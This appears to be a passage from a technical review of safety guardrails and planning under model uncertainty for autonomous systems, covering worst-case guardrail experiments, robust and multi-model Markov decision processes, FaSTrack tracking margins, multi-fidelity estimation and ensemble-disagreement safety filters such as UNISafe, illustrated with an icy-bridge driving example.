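Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a list of ten features, each 0 or 1, and the machine has one hidden list of ten zeros and ones. An arm's average reward is the number of places where both lists have a 1, and each pull adds random noise. The agent's rival theories are the 1,024 possible hidden lists. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls.

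Each guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeded a limit $C$. One used the averaged forecast, one used Proposition 3.3, and several used Proposition 4.5 with different values of $\alpha$. For comparison, another guardrail had access to the hidden list. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and recorded explosions and reward.

With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked an arm and explosions were frequent. This increased the agent's reward up to a point, but with $C = 0.1$ the explosions came early enough to reduce it. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. Proposition 3.3 was about as restrictive, although its assumption of independent data did not hold here. Intermediate values of $\alpha$ gave results similar to those of plain averaging, sometimes worse on both reward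 and explosions and sometimes better on both.

This only weakly supports using the worst-case guardrails in practice. Even though the agent's theories included the true one and the prior was correct, intermediate values of $\alpha$ beat averaging only some of the time. A 95% guarantee would have required $\alpha$ below $0.05/1{,}024$, or about 0.00005, which is among the more restrictive settings.

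Even the guardrail with access to the hidden list had a high rate of explosions at a limit of $C = 0.1$, because small risks add up. If every pull had a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one over 25 pulls would be 93%. The errors were also unevenly distributed. At high values of $\alpha$, the guardrail still overestimated the danger more often than the theory guaranteed, but mostly for fairly safe arms. For arms with a true 50% chance of an explosion, it usually underestimated the danger. An engineer who checks only how often a guardrail overestimates the danger could miss this.

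### Plans with more than one step

When a plan has many steps, the planner should follow it to the end in each model before combining the results. Suppose the firm's cars will make 1,000 fast crossings in freezing weather. Treating the averaged risk of 0.047% as an independent chance on each crossing gives a 38% probability of at least one skid. In separate calculations, a skid is practically certain if D is right and has a 1% probability if S is right, which gives a weighted probability of 1.9%. The expected number of skids is about 0.47 either way, but the separate calculations show that nearly all of them would occur together, in the case where D is right.

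The standard model for such plans is a Markov decision process, in which the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and action. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner has a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible transition models and looks for the policy with the best worst-case return,

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P).$$

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two models. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and then the system returns to the start. The models disagree about which action leads to the good state. In the worst case, a policy without memory can do no better than choose at random every time, while a policy with memory can choose at random once and use the result to choose correctly from then on. If each step counts for 0.9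 times the one before, the worst-case return is 2.4 without memory and 4.3 with it.

A worst-case plan can therefore include testing which model is right. On the bridge, the car could test its brakes gently before choosing a speed. A planner that looks only one step ahead would miss the value of this test. Trial and error is less suitable when the first wrong choice would cause a crash.

These problems are hard to solve. With a short list of models, an engineer can evaluate a policy by running it in each one. If the set is a continuous range of transition probabilities, even checking a policy's worst-case return can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Grand-Clément proves this by converting a well-known hard problem into such a check. That problem is to find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start.

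Planners usually avoid the difficulty by assuming rectangularity, which lets the worst case vary independently from state to state. This makes the calculation manageable but adds worlds that none of the original models describes. Suppose a route crosses two bridges, and only the first is icy in one model and only the second in the other. The expected loss from skidding is 50 under either model. The rectangular version also allows both bridges to be icy, which raises the worst case to 100. The planner would then take a detour with a loss of 75, although the detour is worse than the bridge route under both models.

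In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025) avoid this by keeping a short list of complete models. Their method is meant for cases such as protecting an endangered bird, where experts disagree about how the system works and nobody wants to rank the experts. It treats the identity of the true model as a hidden part of the state and looks for one policy that does well whichever model is true. They tested it on a standard problem in which a rover explores a small grid to find out which rocks are worth sampling. The resulting policy earned nearly as much reward as policies designed for each model, and far more than a policy designed for the wrong one.

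With two rocks, the method took 2 to 5 times as long as solving all the models separately, and with four rocks it took 65 times as long. After an hour, it still had not finished some versions of the bird problem with only three to five states. Bovy and colleagues also warn that the models must measure reward on the same scale. If different teams build the braking model and the simulator, and one team penalizes a skid ten times as heavily as the other, the worst-case rule will follow that team's penalties.

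Averaging over whole plans is also NP-hard when the policy has no memory. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (Su and Petrik, 2024) approximates it with a method called CADP. An older method uses the initial model weights at every step, while CADP adjusts them to reflect how likely each model was to bring the system to its current state. If a car is sliding sideways, for example, model D should get much more weight than it had before the crossing. CADP repeats the calculation until changing the action in any single state no longer improves the result, though changing the actions in several states at once still might.

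Su and Petrik tested CADP on a simulated pest-control problem, using 1,000 models to find the policy and another 1,000 to test it. It scored −361 on average, compared with −542 for the older method and −704 for a planner that first merged all the models into one. A planner given the true model would have scored −168. CADP took 70 minutes, compared with 28 for the merged model. All three methods did about equally well on problems about stock control, HIV treatment and a simulated river. The models in each test were random samples from one distribution, so the results provide little evidence about models that differ in structure.

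### Reducing needless caution

The worst-case rule compares actions only by their worst-case results, even when considering other cases would improve the choice without making the worst case any worse. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one action reaches a rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and another reaches it with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ may be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is zero and both actions are worthless, so the rule treats them as equal, although the second is better for every other value of $\xi$.

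Abate and colleagues call a policy best-effort if no other policy does at least as well under every possible model and better under at least one. Their algorithm first finds all the policies with the best worst-case return, then keeps those that do best in the most favourable case. If several remain, it compares how quickly their returns improve as conditions move away from the worst case. They tested it on a grid where the agent had two ways to make each move. Both had the same worst-case risk of slipping, but one might turn out safer. PRISM, a widely used planning tool, chose the potentially safer option in 21% to 90% of states, depending largely on the order in which the program listed the moves. The new method chose it in every state and less than doubled the running time.

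This improvement takes little computation, so there is little reason not to use it. But it only breaks ties, and the algorithm relies on rectangularity. On the bridge, with a skid penalty of 1,000, the slow crossing has a worst-case penalty of 1 and the fast one has 50, so there is no tie and the car still slows down.

Scheftelowitsch, Buchholz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters*, go further by letting the designer trade some worst-case performance for better results elsewhere. They compare policies on their worst, average and best cases, discard any policy that another beats overall, and leave a person to choose among the rest. The number of remaining policies can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so they use an approximation for larger problems.

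The benefit is easy to see if the car can also choose a third, moderate speed. Suppose the delay cost at that speed is 0.5, and D predicts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a skid, while S still predicts 1 in 100,000. With a skid cost of 1,000, the expected costs are as follows.

| Speed | Under S | On average | Under D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.01 | 0.47 | 50 |
| Moderate | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.5 |
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 1 |

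Averaging leads to the fast crossing, and the worst-case rule leads to the slow one. The moderate speed has an average cost only 0.05 higher than the fast crossing, but it reduces the worst-case cost from 50 to 1.5. An engineer can get this choice by minimising the average cost among actions whose worst-case cost stays below a limit, here 2. This combined rule seems a better default for a mixed set than either rule alone. The weights then affect how the car drives within the limit, but a doubtful weight cannot make the planner accept a severe risk.

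### When every action looks dangerous

If the set of models is large enough, almost any action will look dangerous in at least one of them, so a single speculative model can reverse a decision or rule out every option. Suppose someone adds a model R, in which other traffic hits a slow car from behind in 1 of every 20 freezing crossings, at a cost of 1,000. The worst-case cost of a slow crossing rises to 51, against 50 for a fast one, so the worst-case rule now selects the fast crossing. A guardrail with a 1% threshold would block both speeds and leave the car with no permitted action.

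Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and Bengio and colleagues have no limit on how much this would hamper an agent. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour could help, as in Cohen and Hutter's design. Demonstrations would count against R if drivers regularly crossed slowly without a collision. They would count against D only if drivers also crossed fast on ice, which a careful mentor would not do.

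The better protection is to set a strict standard of evidence for any model that may influence the worst case. D has a mechanism and a skid rate from tyre tests, so R should have to be supported by traffic data or crash reports of similar quality. If both models meet the standard, the worst-case rule can help little more with the choice, because each speed has its own serious danger. The engineer then has to rely on the weights, look for a third action that is acceptable under both models, or collect evidence about whichever danger is cheaper to study.

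### When the true model is missing

Every guarantee above assumes that the set contains the true model, or one close to it. Grand-Clément states that in robust planning, if engineers build the set from data, the policy achieves its promised worst-case return with at least the probability that the set contains the true model. A worst-case rule applied to the ten oil-price models of 1980 would have missed the actual price, because all ten shared one scenario.

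Bengio and colleagues also show that the weights can keep shifting between models when all of them are wrong. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two models give heads a probability of 0.7 and 0.3. Each head multiplies the odds of the first model by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. Five more heads than tails therefore gives odds of 69:1, enough for a 95% pessimistic agent to drop the second model. The difference between heads and tails never settles, so the agent will at times be almost certain of each wrong model.

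On the bridge, the consequences could be worse. If the real skid rate is 1 in 200, D's estimate is a safe upper limit even though D is wrong. But Bayesian weights then shift towards S, so a set based on them will eventually drop D and keep only S's estimate, which is 500 times too low. Reserving 1% of the weight for D prevents this if $\beta$ is at least 0.99, because S can then never make up the whole set by itself. A conservative abstraction that allows any skid rate up to a physical limit would be even safer but would cause more false alarms.

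A gap in the set of models can become more dangerous if the system that proposes actions learns from experience which ones pass the guardrail, because it may then find actions whose harm every model underestimates. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for this. They also leave open how to allow for the errors of a neural network that estimates the weight given to each model when an exact calculation would take too long.

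### When inaction does harm

In the bridge example, a slow crossing costs only 1. If the vehicle is an ambulance and the delay costs 100, the fast crossing is better even under the worst-case rule with a skid cost of 1,000, because the worst-case expected cost of a skid is only 50. The rule handles this correctly as long as the engineers have included the cost of delay. Many safety systems leave it out and count only the harm that an action causes.

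A guardrail that simply blocks actions ignores the risks of blocking them. In the bandit experiment, an episode ended harmlessly if the guardrail blocked every arm. But a car that stops in the middle of an icy bridge can still be hit by the traffic behind it. The guardrail should use every model to predict the outcomes of stopping, slowing and handing over control, and compare them with the predicted outcomes of the action it is about to block.

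When every option looks worthless, Cohen and Hutter's agent asks the mentor. This works for a laboratory robot that can wait for an engineer. But a driver who has been reading may need several seconds to take over, and a car moving at 15 metres per second covers 45 metres in three seconds. A system that has to act within that time needs a fallback, a simpler and trusted behaviour its designers prepared in advance.

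## Planning with cheap and expensive models together

There often isn't time for every model to evaluate every candidate plan before the car has to act, though the rules for combining predictions assume there is. Suppose the car has half a second to choose among 1,000 plans. A braking equation can check all of them in a few milliseconds, but a simulator that takes 100 milliseconds per plan can check only five. The engineer therefore has to decide which parts of the work need the slower model.

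Researchers have divided planning between simple and complex models by time, by situation and by role. Their experiments use models that differ in complexity, unlike most tests of learned ensembles. However, the models are mostly hand-written equations of motion, and most of the tests were run in simulation.

### A detailed start and a simple continuation

A planner needs the most detail about the next few moments, because it will carry out only the first part of a plan before planning again. *Model Hierarchy Predictive Control of Robotic Systems* (Li, Frei and Wensing, 2020) therefore uses a detailed model for the start of each plan and a simple one for the rest. For a four-legged robot moving in two dimensions, the detailed model has 14 state variables describing the trunk and leg joints, and the simple model keeps only the six for the trunk. The computing time for each round of optimisation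 grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables, so a step with the simple model should take about a thirteenth as long as one with the detailed model.

The planner optimises both parts together. At the changeover, it takes the last state of the detailed part, drops the leg variables and starts the simple model from there. The plan's total penalty includes the penalty predicted by the simple model, so the planner is less likely to end the detailed part in a position that leads to a fall later.

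Li and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that planned eight phases of its gait ahead, or about 0.6 seconds, while random pushes disturbed it. The robot began to fall at pushes of 30 newtons when it used only the simple model, but withstood up to 130 newtons with only the detailed one. Using the detailed model for just the first two phases was about as robust as using it for all eight, and took 53% of the computing time. A simulated two-legged robot was harder to balance, and the simple model alone never produced a stable run. Splitting the horizon equally between the two models let it withstand every push below 500 newtons, compared with 600 when it used the detailed model throughout, and again took 53% of the computing time.

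This division is risky if the hazard lies in the simple part of the plan. Suppose the car approaches the freezing bridge at 15 metres per second and uses D for the first half second and S after that. D then covers only the next 7.5 metres. Slowing to 5 metres per second on the dry approach takes 14.6 metres, so when the ice first falls within the part D covers, the car is too close to slow down enough. It reaches the ice at about 11 metres per second. The detailed part would need to cover about a full second here and, in general, must extend far enough ahead to leave room to avoid the hazard.

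### Simplifying only where the models agree

Norby, Tajbakhsh and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Complexity Model Predictive Control*, let the situation decide where the planner uses detail. Their planner may use the simple model for a step of the plan only if all of these conditions hold:

- The step is neither the first nor the last in the plan.
- Filling in the missing variables with reference values, such as the intended leg positions, gives a state that satisfies all the detailed model's limits.
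- The simple model's next state, filled in the same way, matches the detailed model's next state exactly.
- The previous step leads to a state that the simple model can represent without losing anything.

After each round of planning, the program fills in the missing variables and checks every step. Steps that pass can use the simple model in the next round, and the others use the detailed one. New steps at the far end of the plan always start with the detailed model, so the planner takes a distant obstacle into account as soon as it comes within range. If no step passes, the method becomes ordinary planning with the detailed model.

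Norby and colleagues prove that the resulting plans satisfy the detailed model's limits and keep the robot stable, provided the detailed model has no errors. The plans may score slightly worse on the planning objective than the best fully detailed plan. Norby and colleagues also compared four planners on a simulated four-legged robot. The planner that split the work by time used the detailed model for the first quarter of a 0.72-second horizon.

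| Planner | Top speed on flat ground (m/s) | Climbing a 20 cm step | Leaping a 40 cm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple throughout | 3.0 | 10/10 | 0/10 |
| Detailed throughout | 1.5 | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| Split by time | 2.7 | 7/10 | 0/10 |
| Adaptive | 2.3 | 10/10 | 10/10 |

On flat ground the simple planner was best because it was fastest to compute. At the gap, the robot had to lower its body and accelerate well before take-off. The planner that split the work by time applied the leg limits too late, and the robot never jumped far enough. The adaptive planner averaged 7.5 milliseconds of computing time for the gap, compared with 13 for the fully detailed one. These results overstate what the robot could do in real time, because Norby and colleagues slowed the simulation fivefold for the gap and twofold for the step. According to the paper's text, the fully detailed planner failed most of the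 gap trials, but according to its table, the planner succeeded in nine out of ten.

Li and colleagues had more success at a gap of the same width with a plan split by time. Their simple model ignored the legs, so they attached imaginary legs to the trunk, which let the later part of the plan take the gap into account. In simulation, the robot began to accelerate earlier than one using a shorter, fully detailed plan that took about the same computing time. A real robot also jumped a mock gap using a policy computed in advance. The two studies differ in other ways too, but their results suggest the simple model should keep at least a crude version of each known hazard.

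The adaptive method suits S and D well. They agree exactly on warm days and at low speeds, so the car can use S in those conditions and D in all others. A braking equation and a video generator would almost never agree exactly, so the engineer would have to accept a small difference, and the proofs would no longer apply without changes.

### FaSTrack

The third approach plans with a simple model and uses a detailed one to follow the plan. A real vehicle cannot follow a simplified path exactly, so engineers often guess how large a safety margin to add around obstacles. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calculates the margin instead, using a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) as its example.

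1. **The planning model** is a point that moves at up to 0.5 metres per second along each axis and can change direction instantly. A standard path planner can search with it quickly.
2. **The tracking model** describes the quadrotor with ten variables for its position, velocity and tilt. It includes limits on tilt and thrust, and wind of up to 0.1 metres per second along each axis.
3. **The game** takes place in a computer before the flight. The point moves so as to escape from the quadrotor, the wind blows in the least helpful direction, and the quadrotor stays as close as it can. Real planners don't try to escape, but this covers anything they might do.
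4. **The tracking error bound** is the greatest distance that the point can ever put between itself and the quadrotor, starting from the best relative position. Here it is 0.81 metres along each axis.
5. **The enlarged obstacles** come in during the flight. The program expands every obstacle it detects by 0.81 metres on each side and plans a path for the point around the result.
6. **The safety controller** takes over when the quadrotor reaches the edge of the bound. It looks up the best control action in a table from the game. Well inside the bound, any controller will do.

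In symbols, let $r$ be the quadrotor's state relative to the point and $\ell(r)$ the distance between them. The game assigns each starting state the value

$$V(r) = \max_{\text{point, wind}}\; \min_{\text{quadrotor}}\; \max_{t}\; \ell(r_t),$$

where the point and the wind can respond to the quadrotor's control but cannot anticipate it. The bound comes from the lowest value of $V$. The calculation uses only relative positions, so its result applies to any map.

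A one-dimensional case without wind has a simple answer. Suppose the point moves at up to speed $b$ and the vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to $a$. The worst moment comes when the two are moving together at speed $b$ and the point reverses. The vehicle needs a time of $2b/a$ to match the new velocity, and the distance between them changes by $2b^2/a$ in the meantime. If it was half that distance behind the point, it ends up the same distance away on the other side. The bound is therefore

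$$\frac{b^2}{a}.$$

Doubling the planning speed makes the margin four times as wide. For a car, $a$ is at most $\mu g$, so the margin becomes seven times as wide when the friction coefficient falls from 0.7 to 0.1.

In the simulation, the obstacles were stationary, and the quadrotor detected them only when it came within two metres. It stayed inside the bound throughout, and the bound never touched an obstacle. Each cycle took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop computer, mostly for planning. The method treats any opening narrower than 1.62 metres as blocked, even if the quadrotor could fly through it safely on a calm day.

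The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the tracking model. If a car's engineers calculated the margin for dry asphalt, it would be far too small on ice, and the planner could not detect the error. They could calculate one margin for S and another for D, and use the wider one in freezing weather.

### Fast planners with wide margins

A wide margin is unnecessary in open space but can block a narrow passage. *Planning, Fast and Slow* (Fridovich-Keil, Herbert and colleagues, 2017) added a meta-planner that chooses among several planning models with different top speeds. The faster models have wider margins.

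The meta-planner picks random points in the surroundings and tries to connect each one to the nearest point it can already reach. It tries the fastest model first, then the next fastest if the enlarged obstacles block the way, and so on. It keeps looking for quicker routes until time runs out, then chooses the quickest it has found. The vehicle flies fast in the open and slows down near obstacles.

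Switching from a slow model to a fast one is safe because the wide margin contains the narrow one. Switching the other way is harder because the vehicle has to be inside the narrow margin before the slow section begins. It may even have to leave the wide margin first. For example, a car circling a point as tightly as it can cannot get closer to the point without first swinging outwards. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues therefore calculate a separate switching bound, which contains every position the vehicle may pass through during the change. When a new section needs a slower model, the meta-planner checks the previous section against this bound. If the check fails, the meta-planner can discard the new section or plan the earlier ones at a lower speed.

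The pre-flight calculation for a quadrotor with six state variables took 4 minutes 15 seconds. For this vehicle, the switching bound was no wider than the faster model's ordinary margin. In flight, planning usually took well under a second. In simulation, a standard controller let the quadrotor leave its margin near an obstacle, but the safety controller kept it inside. A small real quadrotor also stayed inside its margins as they changed size. Cameras around the room measured its position, so the test did not include on-board sensor errors.

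### Calculating margins for larger systems

The exact calculation becomes exponentially harder as the number of state variables grows. *Robust Tracking with Model Mismatch for Fast and Safe Planning* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2018) puts its practical limit at about five variables, unless the system splits into smaller parts, as the ten-variable quadrotor does. The paper instead uses an approximation that handled an eight-variable example but gives wider margins. *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) covers vehicles that cannot keep up with the planning model, using a margin that grows by a known amount over time.

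Neural networks offer a way past this limit. DeepReach (2020) trains one to estimate which states can lead to a collision. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) addresses a closely related problem. It calculates sets of states from which a vehicle can safely reach its goal, and uses them to guide the training of a neural network that steers the vehicle along a planned path. When a network learns the unsafe region itself, its errors may make an unsafe state look safe, so *ConDR* (2026) trains the network to overestimate that region. The usual alternative is to enlarge the whole region by the worst error anywhere, which causes more unnecessary caution.

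*Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) tests the learned region statistically instead. In simulated runs with random disturbances, its upper limits on the chance of failure were between 0.48% and 1.66%. This assurance is weaker than FaSTrack's, which covers even the worst disturbance within the stated limits. *SCRAMPPI* (2026) still solves the equations on a grid, using graphics processors, but notes that even these numerical results are not exact certificates.

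### Correcting expensive runs with cheap ones

A cheap model can also help to measure how dangerous a plan is, without replacing the detailed model. Suppose an engineer wants to know how often a plan causes harm and the true rate is 1 in 1,000. With $N$ independent detailed runs, the relative standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}},$$

where $p$ is the harm rate. Getting this down to 10% takes 99,900 runs.

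A control variate reduces that number. It is a second quantity that tends to rise and fall with the first and has a known average. Let $X$ be 1 if a detailed run ends in harm and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be the same for a cheap run with the same starting state and the same random inputs. The engineer replaces $X$ with

$$Z = X + c\,(Y - \mu_Y),$$

where $\mu_Y$ is the cheap model's own harm rate. The correction averages zero for any fixed $c$, so $Z$ has the same average as $X$, however wrong the cheap model is. Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the standard result for the best choice of $c$:

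$$c^* = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(Z) = (1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(X),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $X$ and $Y$.

If $\rho$ is 0.9, the variance falls to 19% of its original value, and about 19,000 detailed runs are enough. If the cheap model's harm rate is also 1 in 1,000, $c^*$ is −0.9. The engineer does 19,000 paired runs and counts 25 harms in the detailed model and 24 in the cheap one. The cheap model should have produced 19 on average, so this sample contained more dangerous situations than usual. The corrected count is $25 - 0.9 \times (24 - 19) = 20.5$, which gives a rate of 1.08 in 1,000 instead of 1.32.

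The figure of 19,000 assumes that the engineer already knows $\mu_Y$. If a million additional cheap runs have to supply it, the number of detailed runs rises to about 20,700. When cheap runs cost enough to matter, Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, use a known formula for the best number of cheap runs per detailed run,

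$$\nu^* = \max\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{w_{\text{high}}}{w_{\text{low}}}\cdot\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}\right\},$$

where $w_{\text{high}}$ and $w_{\text{low}}$ are the costs of one run of each kind. If a detailed run costs 100 times as much as a cheap one, the best ratio here is about 21. The engineer then needs some 22,900 detailed runs and 473,000 cheap ones. Together they cost as much as 27,600 detailed runs, still less than a third of the original cost.

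If the simpler model never produces the harm, $Y$ is always zero, so it provides no correction and the engineer needs all 99,900 detailed runs. The two models may still agree closely on travel time or comfort, so a high correlation on ordinary results does not show how many detailed runs the simpler model would save when estimating harm. The correlation on harm is also hard to measure, because 1,000 paired runs have a 37% chance of containing no harm in the detailed model.

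### Training a robot with two simulators

The largest recent tests of this idea are in training, where it is used to estimate a policy gradient, the direction in which to adjust a policy's parameters to increase its average reward. When real or detailed data are scarce, the estimate is noisy and training can fail.

In their 2025 experiments, Liu and colleagues trained simulated walking and hopping robots with only 100 samples per update from a high-fidelity simulator, plus up to 100 times as many from a low-fidelity one. Paired runs in the two simulators began in the same state and used the same random numbers to choose actions. Both simulators were the same program with different gravity or friction, so these tests cover wrong parameter values but not missing structure.

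On two robots, the control variate method beat training on detailed data alone in all eight settings where gravity or friction was between half and double its value in the cheap simulator. At five times the normal value, the correlation and the benefit both collapsed. On a third robot, for which the cheap data were often misleading, the method made little difference in the mild and moderate settings, while training only on cheap data did significantly worse. Training only on cheap data gave a typical final score less than half that of training only on detailed data in five of the 15 settings overall, compared with one for the control variate method.

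The 2026 study extended the method to PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and found that simply substituting PPO often made the gradient estimate noisier, sometimes more than a thousandfold. One reason is that the paired runs diverge. Liu and colleagues restart the simpler model's run from the detailed run's recorded states at regular intervals, which preserves the correlation but can bias the estimate. They also check the correction before every use, and the program uses only the detailed data if the correlation might be zero or the correction increases the variance in the sample.

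With these changes, the method did better than PPO on detailed data alone in 14 of 16 simulated settings, and the other two showed no clear difference. On a real robot arm picking up a cube, training started from a policy that succeeded 40% of the time. After 80 updates with four real attempts each, the success rate was 91.7%, compared with 55.0% using real data alone. Each figure comes from 60 attempts across three training runs. When policies trained in the less detailed simulator already worked well in the detailed one, methods that relied more heavily on the less detailed data gained more.

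These results concern average performance, not rare harm. Each training run on the arm included 320 real attempts. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would have a 73% chance of being absent from all 320, and the control variate could not correct for its absence.

### Screening plans with the cheap model

One way to save time is to use the simple model to shortlist plans and the detailed model to check only those. The detailed model then has no influence on which plans are left out. Norby and colleagues describe two risks for robots that plan in layers. If the simple model is too restrictive, the robot may find no solution in difficult surroundings. If the simple model is too permissive, the robot may choose a movement that the detailed model shows to be impossible only when it is too late.

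In the bridge example, S can discard every safe plan before D checks any of them. Suppose 300 of the car's 1,000 plans cross fast and 700 cross slowly. S predicts almost no skids in any of them, so it ranks them by travel time and passes the five fastest to D. D rejects all five because of the ice. By then the half second is over, and the car has no approved plan, although 700 of the original plans were safe.

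Dangerous plans can also get through. Suppose the engineers save more time by skipping D whenever S predicts a chance of a skid below 1 in 10,000. S predicts 1 in 100,000 for a fast crossing, so the car crosses fast without running D, which the engineers kept for exactly this situation and which would have predicted 1 in 20.

The simpler model's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will shortlist dangerous plans. Suppose it misjudges ten of 1,000 plans. A random shortlist of five would include at least one of those ten about 5% of the time. But if the model shortlists the plans that look fastest, and those ten look fastest because it ignores a danger, all five places will go to misjudged plans.

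A cheap model can be good for correcting estimates but bad for screening. The table assumes that the true harm rate is 1 in 1,000 and that the engineer knows the cheap model's own harm rate.

| Harms the cheap model predicts | Correlation | Detailed runs needed for a 10% error | Harms missed if it screens alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of real harms, and one false alarm for every nine it gets right | 0.90 | 19,000 | 10% |
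| Half of real harms, no false alarms | 0.71 | 50,000 | 50% |
| All real harms, and nine false alarms for each one | 0.31 | 90,000 | 0% |
| None | 0 | 100,000 | 100% |

The model with many false alarms hardly improves the estimate, but it is the only simple model that is safe to use alone for approving plans. It behaves like a conservative abstraction. FaSTrack's enlarged obstacles make a simple planning model conservative in the same way, as long as the tracking model is right. The planner should use any other simple model only to propose plans, and should check the chosen plan with the detailed model before the car acts on it.

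The shortlist also needs variety. If the car reserves two of the five places for the best slow crossing and the best plan that stops before the bridge, D can approve one of them in the first round. This leaves two fewer places for faster plans, which seems acceptable on a freezing night.

Engineers can check for screening errors afterwards by running the detailed model on a random sample of the plans that the simple model approved or rejected. If 1 in 100 approved plans is dangerous, a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous plan. If 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000. The approved sample should come from plans that the car chose, because these are the most likely to have benefited from the simple model's mistakes.

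## Using disagreement between models as a warning

Once a car has run several models on the same plan, it can compare their predictions almost instantly, before it acts. Many planners treat a large gap between the predictions as a sign of danger. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, this worked in some systems and failed badly in others. Nearly all of these experiments used ensembles of learned models with the same architecture, so they don't show whether a simple model and a detailed one would disagree near danger.

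### Measuring disagreement

Suppose $K$ models each predict the state that follows an action $a$. The simplest measure is the variance of their predictions,

$$d_{\text{state}}(a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat s_k - \bar s \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat s_k$ is the state that model $k$ expects and $\bar s$ is the average over the models.

If each model gives a full probability distribution $p_k$, an engineer can measure the divergence between the distributions:

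$$d_{\text{dist}}(a) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Subtracting the average entropy removes the uncertainty due to chance and leaves the epistemic uncertainty.

Both measures treat all differences between predictions alike, whether or not anyone could get hurt. Disagreement about harm compares only the chance of harm $h_k(a)$ under each model:

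$$d_{\text{harm}}(a) = \max_k h_k(a) - \min_k h_k(a).$$

The choice of measure can reverse which of two situations shows more disagreement. Suppose a skid on the freezing bridge would move the car 2 metres sideways. D then predicts an average sideways movement of 0.1 metres, and S predicts almost none. On an empty dry road, two other models predict positions 0.5 metres apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The difference in average position is larger on the dry road, but neither model there predicts any harm.

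| Measure | Freezing bridge | Empty dry road |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in expected position | 0.1 m | 0.5 m |
| Divergence (at most 0.69 for two models) | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Difference in the chance of harm | 5 percentage points | 0 |

An alarm based on position or divergence would go off on the empty road long before it went off on the ice. Harm usually depends on crossing a boundary, such as the edge of a lane, so a few centimetres of disagreement near a boundary can matter more than half a metre elsewhere. Measuring disagreement about harm avoids this problem but requires every model to predict harm. The measured disagreement will also be zero if all the models leave out the same hazard.

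### PETS and MOPO

Researchers used disagreement between models to protect planners from model errors before anyone used it to predict accidents. In 2018, Kurtland Chua and colleagues introduced PETS, which trains several neural networks to predict the next state. It samples rollouts from different networks, so a plan gets a high score only if it does well on average across them.

Tianhe Yu and colleagues followed in 2020 with MOPO, which learns a policy from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try out new actions. It replaces the predicted reward $r$ with

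$$\tilde r = r - \lambda\, u,$$

where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty about the step and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty discourages the policy from relying on predictions the recordings don't support. Later systems often use ensemble disagreement for $u$.

To warn of prediction errors, disagreement only needs to be high where the predictions are wrong. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) supports this use with a test of a robot's world model. Disagreement still tracked prediction error when the test compared only predictions equally far into the future, and the weakest correlation was 0.58. Tracking error is not enough for a safety alarm, because a prediction can be wrong without being dangerous.

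### UNISafe

The best case for using disagreement as a safety signal is UNISafe, a safety filter for robots that work from camera images (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*). A safety filter is a program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to failure. UNISafe treats unfamiliar situations as failures.

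1. The designers train a latent world model on recordings that include some failures, and a classifier that recognises those failures.
2. They train an ensemble of separate networks to predict the next latent state. The divergence between the networks' predictions is the disagreement $u$. It uses a form of entropy that the program can calculate exactly for these predictions.
3. They choose a threshold $\epsilon$ from recordings that they kept out of training.
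4. They count a state as a failure if the classifier recognises it as one or if $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$.
5. Using rollouts in the world model, they train a value function that estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible. They also train a fallback policy that keeps it as far from failure as it can.
6. In operation, the filter lets an action through if the predicted next state has a high enough value. Otherwise the fallback policy acts.

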